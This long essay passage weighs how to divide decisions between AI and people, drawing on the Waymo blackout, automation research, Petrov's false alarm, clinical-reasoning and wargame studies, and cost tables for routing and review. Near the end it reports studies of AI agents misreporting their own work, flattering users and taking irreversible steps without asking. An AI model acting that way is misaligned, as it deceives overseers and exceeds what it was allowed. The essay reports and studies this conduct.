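A person who can handle one rare case well may be unable to handle many at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

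Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

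The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counted at least 63 cases from the blackout in which someone had to retrieve a car. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. The authority also reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it was probably counting stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

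Each request was reasonable on its own. A car that was unsure at a dark junction stopped and asked a person, as supporters of routing would want. But hundreds of cars met the same unfamiliar situation on the same evening. While one car can fail safely by stopping, dozens stopped at junctions can block an ambulance. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the incident shows the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

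The same thing could happen on a claims desk. In the routing example, people receive 575 claims a year. One adjuster who works on them for six hours a day, 230 days a year, can spend 144 minutes on each and finish 2.5 a day, the same number that arrive. Suppose a chemical leak brings in 60 extra claims in one day. The adjuster has no spare time, so the backlog never shrinks. With 20% more staff time, it would take 120 working days to clear. If the adjuster cut the time per claim to 48 minutes, the backlog would clear in 12 working days, but every claim in that period, including any for spinal injuries, would get a third of the usual time.

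An organisation that staffs for the average number of handovers will therefore have too few staff when many people need help at once. It can keep trained people in reserve, agree in advance which cases to take first, or reduce the number of requests. Waymo chose to reduce requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out so that its cars need less confirmation there, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights spike. These changes should help in the next power cut, but perhaps not after an earthquake, when cars might send different kinds of requests. They also leave more decisions to the cars. As a last resort, Waymo could stop the requests by suspending its service, but an insurer has no similar option because it can't stop workers from getting hurt.

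### Remedies and the evidence for them

Bainbridge's first remedy was to have operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical. An insurer could give adjusters similar practice by withholding some claims from the AI and having them decide those claims from scratch. In the 10,000-case example, withholding another 5% of the typical claims, or 495, would cost about 1,200 in extra errors and 9,900 in time. That would be worthwhile if the practice kept adjusters' error rate on the 80 rare cases they receive just 0.3 percentage points lower than it would otherwise be. Nobody has measured whether it would.

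Typical claims keep an adjuster familiar with the work, but they give little practice with spinal injuries. The insurer could have adjusters practice on old spinal injury files with the outcome removed. Bainbridge recommended simulating unlikely events that the trainer knows about but the trainee doesn't. She accepted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies instead of a fixed response to each fault.

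A second remedy is to plant test cases among the real ones. Airports do this with software that adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and tells screeners when they have spotted one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested the idea in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). They had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 test displays with feedback helped the students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed very rare.

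The benefit depended on how closely the tests matched the real targets. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter appeared more often in the tests. Planted claims that mention numb feet might therefore help adjusters spot nerve damage at the base of the spine, but do little to help them spot an injury that nobody has thought of.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including working in pairs and forcing slower answers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was giving people short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback, and this also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with planted test cases did not detect more cancers than having two people read each scan. An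 organisation that can afford a second reader may therefore gain little by replacing that person with test cases.

Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which operators with computer help did worse because they made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's. Planted errors in an AI's drafts could have the same effect if reviewers can't tell them from real ones. The insurer can limit this by telling reviewers which errors were planted right after each test, which also stops a planted refusal from reaching an injured worker.

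The heart-sound experiment gives little reason to rely on having people judge a case before seeing the AI's answer as a safeguard. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that this may still preserve skill, since people keep making the diagnosis themselves, though it takes longer. It also produces a record of their initial judgement. Although the experiment did not test this, an organisation could use that record to send disagreements with the AI to a second person, so that the first does not have to choose between two answers after losing confidence in their own.

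Fewer, clearer alerts also help. Bainbridge thought people need alarms for anything rare and urgent, but that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse them. She wanted alarm systems to help operators find the source of the trouble. She also pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for it until it is too large to control, and recommended that systems warn of unusual corrections. A claims AI might hide a worsening injury in the same way, by approving a little more physiotherapy each month. An alert reading "third extension, no improvement, numbness never checked" shows an adjuster where to start, unlike one reading "low confidence". This advice is sensible, but there is less evidence for better-explained alerts than for planted tests.

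Some failures are almost impossible for one person to notice, however good the alerts. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI's accuracy first fell from 90% to 60%. A doctor would see four errors in ten recordings instead of one, and could easily attribute the difference to chance. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and AI developers to share the job of detecting malfunctions. A hospital that pooled 500 recordings with confirmed diagnoses would see about 200 errors where it expected 50. But pooling works only when there are many cases, and an insurer with a handful of spinal injury claims a year would still depend on the adjuster handling each claim.

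## Which judgement calls need a person to rethink the situation

An adjuster who has the skill and time to take over a claim can still mistake what kind of claim it is. If a worker's apparent back strain is really nerve damage from a chemical, finding a better physiotherapist won't help. *Reorientation* means replacing one's understanding of the situation, rather than making a better choice based on the old one. Some people would reserve certain decisions for humans because they think AI can't reorient.

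### Three accounts of rethinking

John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and later a military theorist, described the process in a 1976 essay, *Destruction and Creation*. People act on a mental picture of the world. When the picture stops matching what they see, Boyd argued, refining it from the inside only makes the mismatch worse. They have to break it into parts, forget how the parts fit together, and combine some of them with parts of other pictures. He later gave the example of making a snowmobile from a skier's skis, a boat's outboard motor, a bicycle's handlebars and a toy tank's treads.

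Boyd is better known for the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of how fighters and armies make decisions. The 1976 essay doesn't mention it. According to a reader's comment on *Bookends* (2016), a post about his work on the blog Slightly East of New, Boyd spoke only of observing, deciding and acting in a 1977 interview. He added "orient" later. The essay relies on analogies to results from logic and physics, which aren't evidence about how people think.

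The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues gave a more testable account in 2007. People fit facts to a *frame*, such as a story or a diagnosis, and the frame affects which facts they notice. When a fact doesn't fit, they can explain it away or question the frame and look for another. Explaining it away is often right, because instruments fail and witnesses make mistakes.

One of Klein's best-known cases is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like a small kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond, and the living room was too hot and too quiet for a fire that size. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement, which he hadn't known existed. He saved the crew by rejecting his first understanding of the situation before he had a new one.

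In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King distinguish two kinds of problem. A *puzzle* has clear rules and a right answer, and people know when they have found it. A *mystery* has no clear definition and no single right answer, so people first have to work out what is going on. Putting a NASA probe into orbit around Mercury was a puzzle, because the laws of planetary motion don't change and planets don't react to forecasts. The probe launched in 2004 and entered orbit in 2011, almost exactly as its engineers had calculated. Whether a bank will survive a panic is a mystery, partly because depositors react to what other people expect.

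An AI can become confident in a wrong explanation if it considers too few alternatives. Suppose a claims AI considers only a strain and a fracture as explanations for a back injury, and starts by treating them as equally likely. The facts in the file would occur in one strain in 10,000 and one fracture in a million. Both explanations fit badly, but the AI has to divide 100% between them, so it ends up 99% sure of a strain. If it also considers "something else", with a starting probability of 1%, and one such case in 100 would look like this, "something else" becomes the most likely explanation, at about 67%.

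Nobody knows how often an unknown cause would produce these facts. Kay and King distrust assigning probabilities to mysteries for much the same reason.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received warnings from Soviet satellites built to detect the heat of rocket exhausts. A siren sounded, and a screen displayed a warning that the United States had launched a missile. Within minutes the system reported four more and rated the information as highly reliable. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were very tense. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine, and he told them it was a false alarm.

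He gave his reasons in later interviews, including one with David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* in 1999. He expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Soviet ground radar showed nothing, although it couldn't detect missiles beyond the horizon and would have missed a real attack at that stage. He admitted that he was relying partly on intuition and thought the odds were about even.

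The system could represent a launch, its location, the number of missiles and a level of confidence, but not the question of why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. It also had no category for sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which investigators later decided was the cause. The same reflections could have caused all five alarms, so the last four added little independent evidence that the first was real.

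Petrov stopped asking how many missiles were coming and asked what could make the system report five. Part of this reasoning is easy to quantify. If one attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, and one fault in five would show about that many, the number alone would make a fault 20 times as likely, relative to an attack, as it was before. A computer could do this calculation if somebody had programmed in the possibility of sensor error and what an attack should look like. Petrov already had both ideas, so he switched to a frame he knew, which is easier than building a new one, the process Boyd described.

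One success can't prove that humans must stay in charge, though people often tell this story as if it did. Petrov is famous because he was right, but the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles aimed at Soviet commanders. He told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, and that it was lucky he was on duty that night. He also didn't control any missiles, and his superiors might have waited for the radar whatever he told them.

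His main clue would also have misled him in another false alarm. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, and showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked separate satellites and radars, which showed nothing, and concluded the warning was false. They needed independent sensors and a good procedure more than insight.

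People sometimes misjudge a situation that a machine has recorded correctly. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Some of the crew reported that the airliner was descending towards them, but the ship's computer had recorded it climbing.

### Five signs that a decision needs rethinking

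The ideas of Boyd, Klein, and Kay and King suggest five signs that a decision may require rethinking the situation. These signs are a rule of thumb and have not been validated as a test.

The most obvious sign is that the facts fit no existing category. In 1981 doctors in Los Angeles reported five young men with a pneumonia that normally affected only people with weakened immune systems. The pneumonia had a name and a treatment, but no known cause explained why these men had it. Theirs were among the first recorded cases of AIDS. A rare disease already on record does fit an existing category, so a doctor or an AI can look it up.

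In other cases the goal itself is in doubt. An adjuster normally tries to get an injured worker back to the same job quickly. If a 61-year-old roofer can no longer climb safely and would rather retrain, a quick return to the roof may not be a success. A better forecast of recovery time won't settle what the adjuster should aim for.

A third sign is that an adversary is exploiting the usual response. Suppose an insurer pays invoices under $500 without review, and a dishonest clinic learns this and splits its bills into invoices of $480. Each invoice looks normal, and processing them faster only pays the clinic sooner. A person has to look beyond the individual invoices and ask why there are so many.

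Some actions change the situation people are trying to judge. If Petrov had reported an attack and Soviet forces had gone on alert, the Americans might have noticed and prepared to strike, so a false alarm could have helped cause a real attack. An insurer that sends an investigator to film an injured worker may lead a cooperative claimant to hire a lawyer. The history of the claim is then a poor guide to what happens next.

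Finally, past success may be the main reason for confidence. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, shuttles had completed 24 missions, some of them with damage to the rubber seals in their booster rockets. The safe returns reassured managers. But 24 flights without a disaster are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 12%, by the same calculation as the rule of three, and none of those flights had launched in weather as cold as it was for *Challenger*'s last launch.

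Anyone who looks hard enough can find one of these signs in almost any case, and Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that experts already see too many exceptions. A stricter test would require the person to name the fact that doesn't fit, another explanation for it, and a way to check which explanation is right. For the worker with back pain, the fact might be numb feet, the explanation nerve damage, and the check a scan. The fire lieutenant would have failed this test because he had no other explanation. So the test should not apply where stepping back does little harm and carrying on could kill someone.

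### High stakes with nothing to rethink

High stakes don't show that a decision needs a person to rethink the situation. Giving a patient the wrong type of blood can be fatal, but hospital staff choose the right type by comparing laboratory results with a table. The danger is a slip, such as a swapped label, and a nurse who reconsiders the matching rules is more dangerous than one who follows them. If software makes fewer slips, the need for rethinking is not a reason to keep the job for people.

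A severe burn claim can cost an insurer millions, but the adjuster recognises it at once and knows that the worker needs a specialist burns unit. A low-stakes problem may need far more rethinking. For example, a shop that sells fewer umbrellas in a wet month loses only a little money, but it has misunderstood its customers.

### The argument that people must do the rethinking

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, James Johnson (2022) takes the firmest position, arguing that AI can't reliably help people understand a strategic environment or make the judgements that inform strategy, let alone replace people in doing so. He expects human involvement to become more important as armed forces rely more on AI.

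An article published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives similar reasons. War is complex and uncertain, so besides large datasets and a machine that generalises from them, commanders need clear intentions, respect for the law and moral leadership, which the article treats as intrinsically human. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) adds that leaders in a crisis often have to see the situation from their opponent's side, or slow events down until people calm down.

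As with the case for human approval, only some of these arguments depend on how well AI performs. Johnson was writing a few months before ChatGPT came out, and better AI could understand unfamiliar situations. The argument about moral leadership would still apply even if AI understood every crisis correctly.

Speed is another worry. An article in War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, argues that the rush to act faster than the enemy is turning Boyd's loop into a straight line from prediction to action. The loop relies on feedback to correct errors, so an army that acts on predictions without reconsidering them could repeat the same misreading very quickly.

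Anthony Pfaff, who also writes for the War College, takes a less absolute view. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), Pfaff builds on Boyd and argues that armed forces should pay less attention to a model's reliability and more to the "cognitive fit" of the whole human-machine team. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of fit: representational, inferential and adaptive. The Soviet warning system seems a clear failure of representational fit, since it had no way to represent sunlight on clouds.

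In Pfaff's account, AI spreads thinking across people, data, models, interfaces and institutions. He wants to preserve human judgement within this network. That aim still allows AI to suggest new explanations for a person to consider.

The opposing case starts from Gerras and Hill's doubts about intuition in war. Those doubts apply even more strongly to a crisis that needs reorientation, because commanders by definition have not practised for that kind. The crew of the *Vincennes* also shows that people under pressure can hold on to a mistaken view of the situation even when the correct facts are in front of them.

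AI might also widen the range of explanations people consider. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, discourage real military use of language models but note that models could let governments explore more scenarios, and more ways to avoid accidental escalation, than wargames with human players, which are slow and expensive. A claims AI could list ten causes of numb feet in seconds, including some the adjuster has never heard of. A person would still have to realise that the list was needed and decide which causes to check.

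Some evidence suggests that models are weak at producing such lists. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reviews a study by Rao and colleagues, who tested 21 leading models on 29 standard patient cases. The models did best on the final diagnosis and treatment, and worst on early reasoning and listing possible diagnoses. The review also covers a study by Ismail and colleagues, in which models met 80–90% of simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32–42% of those most critical to safety.

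### Questions designed to punish habit

The *Einstellung effect* occurs when a familiar method stops people from seeing a better one. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues wrote 100 multiple-choice medical questions to provoke it (*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, 2025). One describes a drowsy patient who takes blood thinners. Doctors would normally suspect a brain bleed and scan the head, but this patient was born without a brain, so a brain bleed is impossible and the right answer is to gather more information. About half the questions offered that option. Three physicians vetted the questions, which required only the knowledge expected of a medical graduate.

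Five physicians averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. The models were also overconfident, often giving the same wrong answer when the researchers repeated a question. In one case o1 recommended measuring a patient's blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

This advantage did not last. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, gave the same questions to models released in 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, and neither its score nor those of three other models differed significantly from the scores of the same five physicians. The test can't show who is better, because it included only five physicians and their average could plausibly lie anywhere between 55% and 75%. The questions had also been public for a while, so some of the newer models may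 have seen them in training.

For 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians had given a wrong answer. Shidara and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently right on 55% of these and consistently wrong on 25%. They suggest that such models may be less prone to fixation than people. But they chose these questions because people had got them wrong, which makes almost any other test-taker look good by comparison. The result is better evidence that people and AI fail on different questions than of less fixation, and that difference would make each useful as a check on the other.

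*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a larger test, with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The second case in each pair repeats most of the first but changes the key evidence, so a different diagnosis is correct. GPT-5 diagnosed 54% of the first cases correctly. On the matching second cases, it repeated the old diagnosis 52% of the time and found the new one only about 29% of the time. In more than a third of its errors, it ignored the decisive symptom altogether.

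The main results compare only AI systems, so they don't show whether doctors would do better. Chen and colleagues also built a system that works out what evidence each possible disease should produce, then checks for it. With the same underlying model, it repeated the old diagnosis 34% of the time instead of 43%, and it got many more of the first cases right. Part of the improvement came from studying similar cases beforehand. Even so, a good procedure can apparently help an AI question a frame.

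Doctors did better in a different kind of test, of how new information should change an initial judgement. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that models often did worse than senior residents (doctors near the end of specialist training), and that the researchers blamed the models' overconfidence.

### Models and experts in simulated crises

Medical questions are puzzles by Kay and King's definition because they have right answers, while crisis simulations are closer to mysteries. Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise the US president during a fictional standoff with China near Taiwan. In the second round, an American AI weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate teams playing the same game.

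The models and the experts often chose similar actions. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on nine. But the models could be more aggressive. If a team began with calming moves, the chance that it turned aggressive in the second round was about 65% for the experts and 86% for GPT-4o.

The simulated advisers also hardly ever disagreed with each other, and describing them all as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. This matters because a colleague's objection is one of the main ways a team finds out that it has misread the situation. All three models are now old. The game had no best answer, so a model that differed from the experts was not necessarily wrong.

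In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose their own. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

In some forecasts, a model identified evidence against its frame but kept the frame. In one game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real nuclear strike. It still forecast only a threat, and the strike came that turn. GPT-5.2 had held back in earlier turns, and its opponents had come to rely on that. An adversary can exploit the usual response in this way. Payne compares this to people, who also identify risks without acting on them. There were no human players,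 so we can't tell from the games whether people would have done better.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested how stable such judgements are. They gave eight models thousands of variations of 151 expert-written scenarios and asked each question five times, with the options in random order. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. The share of answers in which a model threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% to 23% across models.

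The language of the question may matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), cited by Jensen and colleagues, reports that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A commander who asks a model once can't tell a reasoned change in its recommendation from random variation. But the same instability could help someone who wants a range of readings, since asking several models several times would produce more of them.

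### What remains of the human advantage

The largest human lead in these medical tests was 14 percentage points over the best model, on Kim and colleagues' questions, and it disappeared in a rerun published two months later. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of how AI compares with people, still lists "genuine novelty" and calibration (knowing how likely one is to be right) among people's measurable advantages. But these medical tests, like the ones on rare diseases, provide little evidence about novelty, because they measure how well someone replaces a familiar frame with another known one, as Petrov did.

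Doctors in 1981 had to develop a way of understanding the situation that nobody had yet. It is still mostly an assumption that people are better than AI at this. Many people in the past have managed it, but until recently no AI could have tried, and few records exist of the people who failed.

Some human advantages come from access to information rather than better reasoning. An adjuster can visit the factory, notice a smell of solvent and ask other workers whether their feet are numb too, while a claims AI may have only the file. The adjuster needs time for the visit, and the advantage would shrink if the AI could question the workers itself.

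Researchers could test the assumption directly by inventing an illness caused by an imaginary chemical, hiding a few cases among several hundred ordinary claims, and giving the claims to experienced adjusters and to AI. They would measure how soon each reported that the usual explanations didn't fit, and how often each raised a false alarm over an ordinary claim, such as one for a sore back.

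## How to decide where AI should sit in a workflow

The best way to divide work between AI and people can differ from one decision to the next within a single job, and it usually depends on a few estimates. The steps below cover these estimates in the order an organisation needs them. The steps draw on the evidence about routing, review and human performance, but nobody has tested them together.

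1. Split the job into separate decisions.
2. For each decision, list the rare cases and what a mistake on each would cost.
3. Find out whether someone could notice an error and undo it in time.
4. Estimate how often AI and people err, separately for typical and rare cases.
5. Choose the arrangement with the lowest total cost.
6. Set the triggers that pass a case to a person.
7. Check that those people have enough time and practice.
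8. Settle in advance what evidence would widen or narrow the AI's role.

### Decisions, rare cases and what they cost

A claims adjuster makes at least six kinds of decision: whether the policy covers the worker, whether the injury came from the job, which treatments to approve, whether to pay each invoice, when the worker can return, and what lump sum to offer to close the claim.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) gives a formal reason to separate typical cases from rare, high-stakes ones. In its model, an organisation gives the whole of a task to whichever performer, human or AI, costs less after an allowance for risk. Apart from exact ties in cost, people and AI share work only if it consists of tasks with different costs or a rule reserves part of it for people. Without such a rule, an insurer that treats "claims" as one task will give AI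 all of it or none. The paper leaves open how exceptional problems should move up to someone more senior, which is the hard part on a claims desk.

The next step is to list the rare cases for each decision. For treatment approvals, the list might include nerve damage that looks like a strained back, and an operation that the insurer wrongly refuses. Lawsuits, successful appeals and the most expensive past claims are good places to look for such cases. The cost estimate for each case should include only the extra cost caused by the mistake. The list also needs an entry for cases nobody has thought of, with a wide range of possible costs instead of a single figure.

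Asking staff what has gone wrong before can miss failures they have experienced. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 types that the researchers had collected from online posts. The participants then read short scenarios, each illustrating one type, and every type had happened to at least one of them. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about agents that flatter the user had experienced this, but no participant had mentioned it before reading the scenarios.

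An insurer could do the same by showing adjusters short written examples and asking whether they have seen anything similar. The list will probably still have too few serious cases, because participants rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, and most worked in software or research, so the exact figures may not apply to claims adjusters.

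### Errors someone can undo, check and count

Some errors are easy to undo but hard to notice, and others are the reverse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, therefore lists *reversibility* and *verifiability* separately among 11 characteristics of a task. It recommends stricter safeguards for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or sending an external email.

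When deciding where to use AI, it is useful to ask how long an error stays reversible and whether anyone would notice it in that time. An insurer can check and reverse an invoice payment. It can easily check the arithmetic of a lump-sum settlement, but may be unable to reopen the claim once the worker has signed. It can stop a course of physiotherapy on any day, but a wrong approval looks just like a right one. If nerve damage can become permanent before the insurer reviews the treatment at six weeks, the approval is irreversible in practice.

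A check also has to cover the result itself, because an AI's account of its own work may be wrong. Mittal and colleagues used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of failures in Reddit posts. In about 10% of these descriptions, an agent had misreported what it did. One user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged. People post about failures that annoy them, so these figures don't show how often agents misreport their work.

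The next step is to find the error rates, but a supplier will often have only an average. In January 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. According to Deseret News (2026), Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The AI in the 10,000-case example is right 99.2% of the time, but its errors cost nearly three times as much as a person's. A buyer would need to know which patients made up the other 1% and what would have happened to them under the AI's plans.

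An insurer can estimate its own error rates by giving the AI and its adjusters the same old files with the outcomes removed. Suppose it finds 40 files that turned out to be rare cases, and the AI gets 12 wrong while the adjusters get four wrong, for error rates of 30% and 10%, as in the example. With so few files, the AI's true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 47%, and the adjusters' from about 3% to 24%. The insurer should use these ranges in the next step, because the best arrangement may differ between the low and high ends.

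### Published schemes for choosing an arrangement

Several researchers have proposed ways to use such facts to decide where AI should sit in a workflow. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) presents the most detailed one, the Human-AI Integration Framework, which is designed for teams of professionals who use AI. The framework sorts work into four tiers, plus a category for work that excludes AI.

| Tier | What the AI does | What people do |
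|---|---|---|
| AI-restricted | Nothing | All the work |
| 1 | Assists | Lead the work |
| 2 | Produces the output | Review all of it before delivery |
| 3 | Produces the output | Check a sample afterwards |
| 4 | Works alone within set limits | Handle exceptions and audit from time to time |

To find the tier, a team rates the task on four scales: how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done on this type of task so far. A matrix then gives the tier for each combination of ratings it covers.

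Approving physiotherapy and similar treatment for back injuries, for example, is a well-defined task because there are request forms and treatment guidelines. An adjuster can verify an approval with some effort, so ease of verification is rated medium. If the AI has handled such requests well for several months, its ability counts as "established". The matrix then gives Tier 3 if the consequences of an error are low, Tier 2 if they are medium and Tier 1 if they are high.

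Most wrong approvals waste a few hundred dollars, which suggests low consequences and Tier 3. AI would decide, and adjusters would check 20% of its decisions, the starting rate Bara recommends for teams without past data. But a wrong approval that delays surgery can leave a worker without the use of a leg. That suggests high consequences and Tier 1, with an adjuster working on every request.

Bara's matrix uses a single rating of consequences for each task and doesn't account for how often the serious case occurs. If the insurer rates all the requests as one task, it must either leave the rare ones to AI or give all the typical ones back to adjusters. It can instead treat requests that mention numbness, weakness or earlier back surgery as a separate task with its own rating, but this works only if the request form asks about them.

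Bara hasn't tested the scheme in a real organisation and describes its thresholds as estimates. The paper's invented example also departs from the matrix. In it, a software team uses AI at Tier 1 to help write a script that moves live customer data, even though the team rates the consequences as high and the AI's ability as only "emerging". The matrix's only row for emerging ability rules out AI. The scheme's working rules are more useful than its exact tiers. For example, every AI output must have a named person who answers for it, and teams must keep a register of what they have delegated and why.

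Tomašev and colleagues ask for more information than Bara does. Besides reversibility, they consider how uncertain the task is, how much background knowledge it needs and how far success is a matter of taste. They argue that no single level of oversight suits every task. Fixed checks can work in a stable setting, while uncertain work needs people who can step in when something unexpected happens. They also point out that careful monitoring of a high-stakes task can cost so much that using a person is cheaper.

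In 2019, Lubars and Tan instead asked people what they want to delegate. On average, respondents didn't prefer full automation for any of the 100 tasks. Their answers were most closely related to whether they trusted AI to do the task well and protect their interests. The survey also covered motivation, such as whether people enjoy a task or want to master it, which Bara's matrix leaves out. These preferences matter to an organisation because adjusters who distrust an AI may ignore it even when it is right. But trust is a poor substitute for a measured error rate, and respondents often disagreed about the same task.

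### The 10,000 cases under each arrangement

The full comparison uses the 10,000-case example with the same error rates and costs as before. A person's time still costs 20 per case, and the routing rules still send people 5% of the typical cases. Reviewing an AI's draft costs 10.

| Arrangement | Errors | People's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,504,950 | 0 | 1,504,950 |
| Routing that catches 80% of rare cases, with people out of practice | 1,306,188 | 11,500 | 1,317,688 |
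| AI drafts, and review catches half of all errors | 752,475 | 100,000 | 852,475 |
| Person alone | 529,700 | 200,000 | 729,700 |
| Routing that catches 80% of rare cases | 706,188 | 11,500 | 717,688 |
| Routing that catches 95% of rare cases | 556,188 | 11,800 | 567,988 |

In the second row, people err on 25% of the rare cases they receive, instead of 10%. Routing can therefore be the best arrangement in the table or nearly the worst, depending on how well the rule finds rare cases and how well people handle them.

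With an 80% catch rate, routing beats a person working alone by about 12,000, or less than 2%. Very small changes in some estimates would reverse that result. The next table starts from routing at 80% and changes one estimate at a time.

| Estimate | Value in the example | When another arrangement becomes cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cases the rule catches | 80 of 100 | Below 79: person alone |
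| People's error rate on the rare cases they receive | 10% | Above 10.3%: person alone |
| Cost of an error on a rare case | 50,000 | Above about 53,000: person alone |
| AI's error rate on rare cases | 30% | Above 31%: person alone. Below 21%: review. Below 4%: AI alone |
| Share of errors that review catches | 50% | Above 59%: review |
| Cost of an error on a typical case | 100 | Below about 49: person alone. Above about 3,700: review |

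The ranking depends mainly on what happens to rare cases. The cost of a typical error would have to halve or rise more than 35-fold to change the ranking, while the AI's error rate on rare cases would have to move by only a percentage point or two. The test on 40 old files is consistent with a rate anywhere from 17% to 47%. Review, routing and a person working alone are each cheapest somewhere in that range, so 40 files are too few to choose between them.

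Routing is much safer if the rule catches 95% of rare cases. A person working alone would then be cheaper only if people's error rate on the rare cases they receive rose above about 13%, or if an error on a rare case cost more than about 210,000. An insurer unsure which arrangement to choose may gain more from a better routing rule than from a better AI.

The figure for review optimistically assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct answer. If they overturned 1% of the AI's correct decisions, the total would rise by about 45,000.

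When the totals are this close, it makes sense to choose the arrangement that is easier to reverse. An insurer that keeps its adjusters on every claim can still hand claims to AI next year, but if it lets most of them go, it can't quickly get them back. Whatever the totals are, some decisions should stay with people, such as those the law requires a person to make. Decisions that show signs of needing someone to rethink the situation should also stay with people until AI has passed a test on similar ones.

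### Triggers, time and practice

A useful trigger specifies the fact that sets it off, who receives the case, how soon, and what the AI must stop doing in the meantime. A trigger for back injuries might be "Any case that mentions numb feet or weak legs goes to a senior adjuster the same day, and the AI approves no further treatment until the adjuster replies."

Triggers can be set to send people more cases than necessary, because a false alarm costs much less than a missed rare case. In the example, a trigger that sends 200 extra typical claims a year to people pays for itself if it catches one more rare claim every two years.

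Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents to stop and ask a person when a request looks safe but is ambiguous in context. This would help with cases that no trigger covers, but it relies on the agent to notice the ambiguity. In the failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit, agents took a serious or irreversible step without asking in 276 cases and asked unnecessarily in 81. Users may complain more about damaging failures, which could explain the difference. Even so, ordinary software, rather than the agent, should apply the most important triggers.

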